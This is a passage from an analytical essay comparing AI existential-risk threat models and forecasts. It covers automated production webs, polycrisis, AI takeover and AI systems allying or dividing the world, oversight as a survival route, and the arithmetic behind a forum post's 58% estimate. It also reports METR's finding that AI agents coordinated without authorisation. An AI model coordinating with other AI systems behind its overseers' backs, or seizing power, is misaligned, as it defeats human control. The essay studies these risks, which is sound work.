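Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract more business, so stricter countries have to relax theirs or lose importance. A much faster version begins with automated organisations that trade in a digital currency. Within about two years, three of them have divided the Earth between them and are covering it with factories. This outcome is clearly multipolar, but none of the three powers is a nation.

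The result stays the same because competitive pressure drives the process, not any particular company. Critch compares it to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the rest keep going and the stray soon catches up, and it doesn't matter who is in front. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the idea, commented as tkgilbert that a market's structure can explain such a failure better than the choices of particular firms. Shutting down one dangerous company would not be enough, because another could take its place.

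One reviewer of the post questioned how efficient real companies are. Large ones can waste money for years, and customers may object to automation. The reviewer still considers the post one of the most important on AI risk, and expects that a more detailed story could resolve most of these problems. Another reviewer thinks that the biggest dangers come from AI systems with goals of their own, and that the post draws attention away from those dangers. Critch thinks that giving AI systems better goals and reducing the pressure to compete are complementary approaches, and that people could pursue both.

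A harder objection is that competition alone may not explain the disaster. A company whose AI faithfully served its shareholders could automate just as fully, trade with the same partners and produce goods just as efficiently. It would then use its profits as the shareholders wished, and presumably none of them would want an Earth without oxygen. If so, the disaster also requires the companies' AI systems to be misaligned.

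Kulveit and colleagues argue that every AI could do what its user asked while the economy gradually stopped meeting people's needs. Pollution is somewhat similar, since each factory can serve its owners well while the factories together ruin the air. But faithful AI systems could warn their owners and help them negotiate limits. If the owners stayed in control, people who owned nothing might lose all their power, but humanity would not be disenfranchised.

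It seems that all humans would lose their influence only if some of the AI systems were misaligned, or if owners and governments were so afraid of falling behind that they gave AI authority they couldn't take back. The second possibility is serious among rival states, which may not trust each other enough to agree on limits even if their AI systems recommend doing so.

### Societies that break down

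In these accounts, the economy keeps growing after it stops benefiting people. Institutions could also fail because AI causes more problems than they can handle.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) begins with a world that humans still run and that no single actor dominates. AI changes this world quickly, but not too quickly for people to follow, and no AI has an insatiable goal. AI might still cause several kinds of harm at once, including cyberattacks, disinformation, unemployment and wider access to biological weapons. A polycrisis occurs when such harms interact and become much worse together than they would be separately.

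They could do so by making society less able to respond. Unemployment and inequality can lead to unrest and weaken the state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust it, much as Covid at its peak left British health services with little spare capacity. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problems are. The rich have less reason to act because they can pay to protect themselves.

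Bales describes three ways shared power among nations could end in existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain extreme power and keep it. People could hand so many decisions to competing AI systems that nobody controlled society's direction any more. Or AI systems could take over, which would be easier in a society that had already given them a great deal of power and couldn't organise a defence. A less capable AI could then succeed, and an AI with less desire for power could think the attempt worth the risk. This weakens Thorstad's objection that only an AI with extreme goals would try.

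One example of extreme power is a small number of nations holding almost all geopolitical power. The joint project in story 2A could fit that description even if everything went to plan, because only the governments of nuclear-armed states would decide what the superintelligence did.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually make society fragile, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a permanent collapse. The process resembles a power cut that spreads because each failed station overloads the next.

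Kasirzadeh's main example is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the expected new jobs have not appeared in large numbers. Fake recordings have made rational public debate almost impossible. Hackers use networks of household devices to attack power grids, and people censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Researchers already study similar problems as ordinary social risks, so Kasirzadeh argues that they should not treat social and existential risks as separate subjects.

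The four accounts overlap, and Bales presents the polycrisis model as complementary to Kasirzadeh's. But the four differ on who would hold power at the end.

| Account | What goes wrong | Who holds power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions keep working but no longer need people | AI systems, perhaps with none of them in overall control |
| Production web | Automated companies compete to produce more and use up what people need | Many automated companies |
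| Polycrisis | Interacting harms leave society unable to respond | A few humans, or AI systems |
| Accumulative risk | Small disruptions make society fragile until a shock brings it down | Possibly nobody |

A collapse would therefore be a different kind of catastrophe from rule by one AI or by many. In Bostrom's scheme, it would count as permanent stagnation only if humanity never recovered, which is the hardest part to establish. The forum post treats even a global nuclear war as a delay, and someone who accepts that would need a reason to think a collapse caused by AI would last longer.

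Harms can also interact in helpful ways. Bales points out that a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms. He focuses on harmful interactions to show that a polycrisis is plausible enough to investigate. Kasirzadeh leaves open how to calculate the threshold beyond which society becomes too fragile. Neither account helps forecasters much in choosing a probability.

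### Allies among the AI systems

If several AI systems were powerful but none could defeat the rest, people might be able to ally with some of them against others. In his paper on takeover, Bales suggests that such alliances would make using force riskier for an AI and so give it more reason to trade.

Human help would matter only if the AI systems were closely matched. Suppose two rivals have strengths of 100 and 95, and humans can add 10. With human help, the weaker AI wins by 105 to 100. But if its strength is 80, it loses even with human help. As AI systems become more capable, the human contribution is likely to become smaller, and the rivals would have to be more closely matched for either to want it.

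According to research cited by Bales, trade between two countries makes war between them less likely, but trade with many partners can make war more likely, because each country then depends less on any one of the others. If the same holds for AI, trade would protect people best in a world with only one advanced AI. People need several advanced AIs if they want allies among them, but each would then have other partners to trade with and less reason to keep the peace with humans.

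AI systems might also cooperate with each other better than with humans. Bales lists this as an open question, along with whether humans would have anything to offer an alliance. If AI systems can make binding agreements that humans can't join, they could divide the world among themselves and avoid the damage of fighting, as three of the automated organisations do in Critch's fastest story.

Developers could try to prevent this by forbidding AI systems to coordinate and rewarding any that report a plot. Dictators use informers in much the same way, and fear of betrayal stops some conspiracies, but many dictators still eventually fall to a coup. Informers might therefore delay people's loss of control rather than prevent it.

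METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had coordinated without authorisation. Developers therefore can't assume that telling AI systems not to coordinate will stop them. But human alliances would depend on AI systems with different goals, which may cooperate less readily than agents with similar goals. Unauthorised coordination also doesn't show by itself that AI systems seek power over people.

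### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have begun to talk about these dangers. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, the two countries announced a new dialogue on AI.

A dialogue falls far short of the joint project in story 2A or the enforceable treaty in story 2D, and it does not mean that either country has agreed to slow down. The statement on nuclear weapons is more specific, but it covers only one kind of decision and includes no inspections. It would not stop either country from handing the rest of its armed forces, or its economy, to AI systems.

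A direct line between governments for discussing incidents quickly would help even without a treaty. If AI agents broke into another country's computers without orders, the victim could easily mistake this for an attack by a foreign government. Under MAIM, it might respond by sabotaging that government's AI projects. A direct line would let the two governments talk before the victim retaliated, although each would still have to decide whether to believe the other.

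## How the counting rule changes the probabilities

Nearly every plan for supremacy or for shared power can end in catastrophe, but that is true whether a plan fails in one attempt out of a hundred or in 99. Adding detail to a story about failure doesn't make the failure more likely. A forecaster also has to estimate how likely each plan is to be tried and how often it would fail.

### How the forum post reaches 58%

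*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* gives both estimates. The first two columns of figures below show them, and the figures in the other columns follow from these two.

| The leading AI project attempts | Probability of the attempt | Chance that it avoids catastrophe | Attempt without catastrophe | Attempt that ends in catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A unipolar outcome | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/6 (17%) | 1/2 (50%) |
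| A multipolar outcome | 1/3 | 3/4 | 1/4 (25%) | 1/12 (8%) |

The total probability of existential catastrophe is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12, or about 58%. Unipolar attempts account for six sevenths of this, because the author considers them more likely and more dangerous. Nearly any attempt at shared power can end in catastrophe, but the author expects three out of four to avoid it.

These numbers are one person's guesses. The post gives no data or model for them, only two reasons why bids for supremacy would fail more often: "corner-cutting on safety and potential for misuse". Fairly small changes in the guesses change the total a lot. It would fall to 42% if bids for supremacy avoided catastrophe half the time instead of a quarter, or if the leading project were twice as likely to try for shared power as for supremacy, instead of the reverse.

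### The same forecast under other rules

Someone who shares all of the author's beliefs about what will happen could still report different probabilities by labelling the outcomes differently. The recounts below are calculated from the post's table but do not appear in the post.

Carlsmith gives a 95% probability that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, which leaves a 5% chance that the AI-run future is good enough not to count. Multiplying the post's 58% total by this 95% lowers it to about 55%. Using the superforecasters' 40% instead would lower it to 23%.

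Counting locked-in human rule as a catastrophe raises the total. If half of the successful unipolar outcomes are tyrannies that nobody can remove, including them adds 1/12, or about 8 percentage points, and the total rises from 55% to 64%.

| How the worlds are labelled | Catastrophe | Unipolar | Multipolar | Good AI-run future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post's rule | 58% | 17% | 25% | – |
| 5% of its catastrophes are good AI-run futures | 55% | 17% | 25% | 3% |
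| As above, and half of unipolar successes are catastrophes | 64% | 8% | 25% | 3% |
| 60% of its catastrophes are good AI-run futures | 23% | 17% | 25% | 35% |
| AI-run worlds go under unipolar or multipolar | 0% | 63% | 37% | – |

The last row sorts worlds only by how many rulers they have, without applying the post's rule. Its figures are based on the assumptions that every catastrophe leaves AI systems in charge and that a single AI rules in four out of five cases. A reader who saw only "unipolar: 63%" might think that one nation would probably dominate the world, but the author gives that a probability of 17%.

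Counting tyrannies as catastrophes also widens the gap between the two kinds of attempt. On the post's figures, an attempt at shared power is three times as likely to avoid catastrophe as a bid for supremacy. If half of the successful bids for supremacy count as catastrophes, the ratio rises to six.

It isn't clear how many human tyrannies the 58% already includes. The author mentions misuse as a cause of catastrophe, which suggests that humans remain in charge in some of these worlds, but also describes the 58% in a comment as the chance that AI takes over. If the 58% does include some human tyrannies, fewer would be left among the successes, and the addition should be smaller than 8 points.

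### Whether an attempt is itself a catastrophe

We can apply Greaves's expected-value test, with her suggested thresholds of α = 50% and α = 90%, to the moment when the leading project commits to a bid for supremacy, before anyone knows the outcome.

Suppose every future without a catastrophe is worth 100, and every catastrophe is worth 0, the same as extinction. Before the project has chosen, the future has an expected value of 5/12 × 100, or about 41.7. Once it bids for supremacy, only a quarter of futures avoid catastrophe, so the expected value drops to 25. The bid lowers the expected value by 40%, so it isn't an existential catastrophe at either threshold.

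The result changes if one nation's supremacy is worth less than shared power. If a successful unipolar outcome is worth 50, the expected value falls from 33.3 before the choice to 12.5 after it. This 62.5% loss counts as an existential catastrophe at α = 50% but not at α = 90%.

| Value of a successful unipolar outcome (multipolar = 100) | Expected value before the choice | Expected value after a bid for supremacy | Loss |
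|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 41.7 | 25 | 40% |
| 75 | 37.5 | 18.75 | 50% |
| 50 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 62.5% |
| 10 | 26.7 | 2.5 | 91% |

By these figures, at α = 50%, a bid for supremacy is an existential catastrophe if the winner's rule would be worth less than three quarters as much as shared power. The bid would still count as one if it later succeeded and the winner governed well.

As with an AI takeover, the loss also depends on how likely people thought the bid was beforehand. If they had given it a probability of 10% instead of two thirds, the expected value would have fallen from 70 to 25, and the loss in the first row would have been 64% instead of 40%.

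### When the attempt is only a symptom

All of these losses are calculated on the assumption that the attempt causes the danger. But the post's 1/4 and 3/4 are conditional probabilities of things going well in worlds where the leading project makes each kind of attempt, and those worlds may differ in other ways too. A government is more likely to bid for supremacy if its rivals are hostile and superintelligence is arriving quickly, and both would be dangerous whatever the government did.

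Suppose there are two kinds of world. In a tense world, humanity avoids catastrophe 5% of the time, and in a calm one 85% of the time. The leading project's choice makes no difference in either. Now suppose that three quarters of bids for supremacy take place in tense worlds, but only one in eight attempts at shared power does. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are then:

- Bid for supremacy: 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 85% = 25%
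- Attempt at shared power: 0.125 × 5% + 0.875 × 85% = 75%

These figures match the post's exactly, even though the choice has no effect. If a diplomat persuaded a government in a tense world to share power, humanity's chances would still be 5%.

In this example, conditioning on a bid for supremacy lowers expected value by 40%, because the bid is evidence of a tense world. Counterfactual imaging gives no loss, because the bid doesn't make the world tense. Under Greaves's preferred version of the test, the bid would therefore be bad news about the future but not a catastrophe.

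The example is extreme, and the choice almost certainly has some effect. Projects cut corners on safety because they are racing, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model this directly raises the chance of disaster. The conditional figures could even understate the harm the choice does. If governments mostly bid for supremacy when AI looks easy to align, such bids happen in relatively safe worlds.

According to the post, a unipolar outcome requires secrecy and acceleration, while most routes to a multipolar one require transparency and agreements that governments can verify. Someone who wants to use the forecast to recommend one of these policies needs to know how much the policy would change the result, and the gap between 25% and 75% doesn't measure that.

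### Gaps between the three outcomes

The post's three probabilities add up to one. They should do so only if every possible future fits exactly one of the three outcomes, but several futures fit none of them or more than one.

The table counts any bid for supremacy that avoids catastrophe as a unipolar outcome. But two of the post's multipolar stories begin with a state building superintelligence in secret. In story 2B, rivals discover the project and force it to join a multinational one, and in story 2C, the winner gives up its advantage. If a quarter of the bids that avoided catastrophe ended in one of these ways, the unipolar total would fall from 17% to 12.5%, the multipolar total would rise to 29%, and the probability of catastrophe would stay the same.

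Story 2C also conflicts with the definition of a multipolar outcome, which requires that no nation has a decisive strategic advantage. The winner in that story has one for a while. The definition would fit better if it said that no nation keeps such an advantage.

The outcomes also cover different lengths of time. An existential catastrophe is permanent, and in the post's unipolar stories the winners shape the rest of history, but a multipolar outcome has to last only until the end of the 21st century. The author puts the chance of entering one of the three outcomes by the end of 2031 at around 50%, so a multipolar outcome might need to last only about 70 years.

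A small yearly risk adds up over long periods. If an arrangement of shared power has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of collapsing into catastrophe, the chance that it does so is about 7% within 70 years and about 86% within 2,000 years. A world that shares power until 2100 and loses control to AI in 2150 fits two of the outcomes, and the 25% for multipolar outcomes presumably includes some worlds like this. The 58% may therefore underestimate the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if every guess behind it is right.

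The table in effect gives a world without superintelligence a probability of zero. If we gave it 10% and reduced the other outcomes in proportion, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 58% to 52.5%. If no nation gained a decisive advantage by other means, such a world would also be multipolar by the post's definition, without anyone having to negotiate a treaty or align an AI.

### Counting the ways to survive

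The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, include worlds without superintelligence from the start. They estimate P(doom), the probability that AI destroys humanity, by looking at four ways in which people could survive:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to threaten humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research that would make AI that powerful.
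- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. P(doom) is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has, and so on. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne illustrate this with five imaginary forecasters. The last column below is an addition to their table. It leaves out the two plateaus to give the probability of doom if someone builds extremely powerful AI.

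| Forecaster | Chance of success for each way, in the order above | P(doom) | P(doom) if extremely powerful AI exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90%, 90%, 90%, 90% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Moderate optimist | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 6% | 25% |
| Alignment fan | 10%, 20%, 50%, 40% | 22% | 30% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 48% | 72% |
| Pessimist | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 66% | 81% |

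The forum post excludes worlds without superintelligence, so its 58% is more comparable with the last column than with the one before it. The moderate optimist could give P(doom) as 6% or 25%, depending on whether the question assumes that extremely powerful AI will exist.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also differ from the post on what counts as doom. They include extinction, a drastic fall in population over thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy, in which AI dominates people so completely that they can't make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. They exclude "mere loss of control", in which AI systems hold political power but leave people considerable personal freedom. In Bales's terms, humanity could be disenfranchised and still survive. That same world would probably count as an existential catastrophe by the post's standard.

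Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also describe a "multipolar" survival story, in which several misaligned AI systems fail to destroy humanity because they are locked in a stable conflict. Under the forum post's rule, this would be a catastrophe if people had lost their power. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne doubt that the stalemate would last for the few thousand years they are concerned with, because the balance between danger and safety would keep shifting. Under their definition, though, whether a world counts as doomed could depend on how many AIs rule it, which is never the case under the post's rule.

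### What surveys ask

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the fourth round of a survey of people who publish at leading AI venues. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers answered in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. The researchers gave the worst outcomes a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18.3%.

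According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the question concerns "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the forum post's third outcome, but respondents must decide for themselves how to classify borderline cases such as a comfortable life under AI rule or a human dictatorship. The question also doesn't assume that anyone will build superintelligence, so researchers who doubt that this will happen should give lower answers.

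| World | Forum post | *AI Survival Stories* | AI Impacts' question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills everyone | Catastrophe | Doom | Counts |
| AI holds political power but people keep their personal freedom | Catastrophe, if they are disempowered | Survival | Depends on what the respondent considers severe |
| A permanent human tyranny relies on AI | Unclear | Outside the definition of doom | Depends on how the respondent reads "human species" |
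| Nobody builds superintelligence | Set aside | Survival | Lowers the probability |

The question combines extinction with disempowerment, so nobody can work out what the answers would be under a different counting rule. A researcher who answered 10% might mean 9% for extinction and 1% for AI rule over living humans, or the reverse.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 round. In the later round, the median doubled to 10% while the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51% of researchers in the later round gave at least 10%, so a fairly small shift in opinion may have been enough to move the median from one round number to the next.

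About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied. Portfolio adds that the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew it. AI Impacts found in 2023 that researchers who had barely thought about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as everyone else, so a higher reply rate among people already worried about AI can't alone explain that result. AI Impacts still treats the answers as rough guesses.

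The choice of respondents can affect the answers even more than the wording of the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* put a slightly altered version of the question to the audience at a Harvard event, and the mean answer before the event was 50.5%. These people had chosen to attend a discussion of existential risk, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers or the general public believe.

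Some surveys use "catastrophic" for much smaller losses. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, gives more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as examples of catastrophic harm. For each of 18 of the 24 kinds of AI risk they considered, the experts put the probability of such harm within five years at 10% or more if current trends continue. A forecaster could agree with all 18 estimates and still think an existential catastrophe was extremely unlikely, since humanity could recover from any loss of that size.
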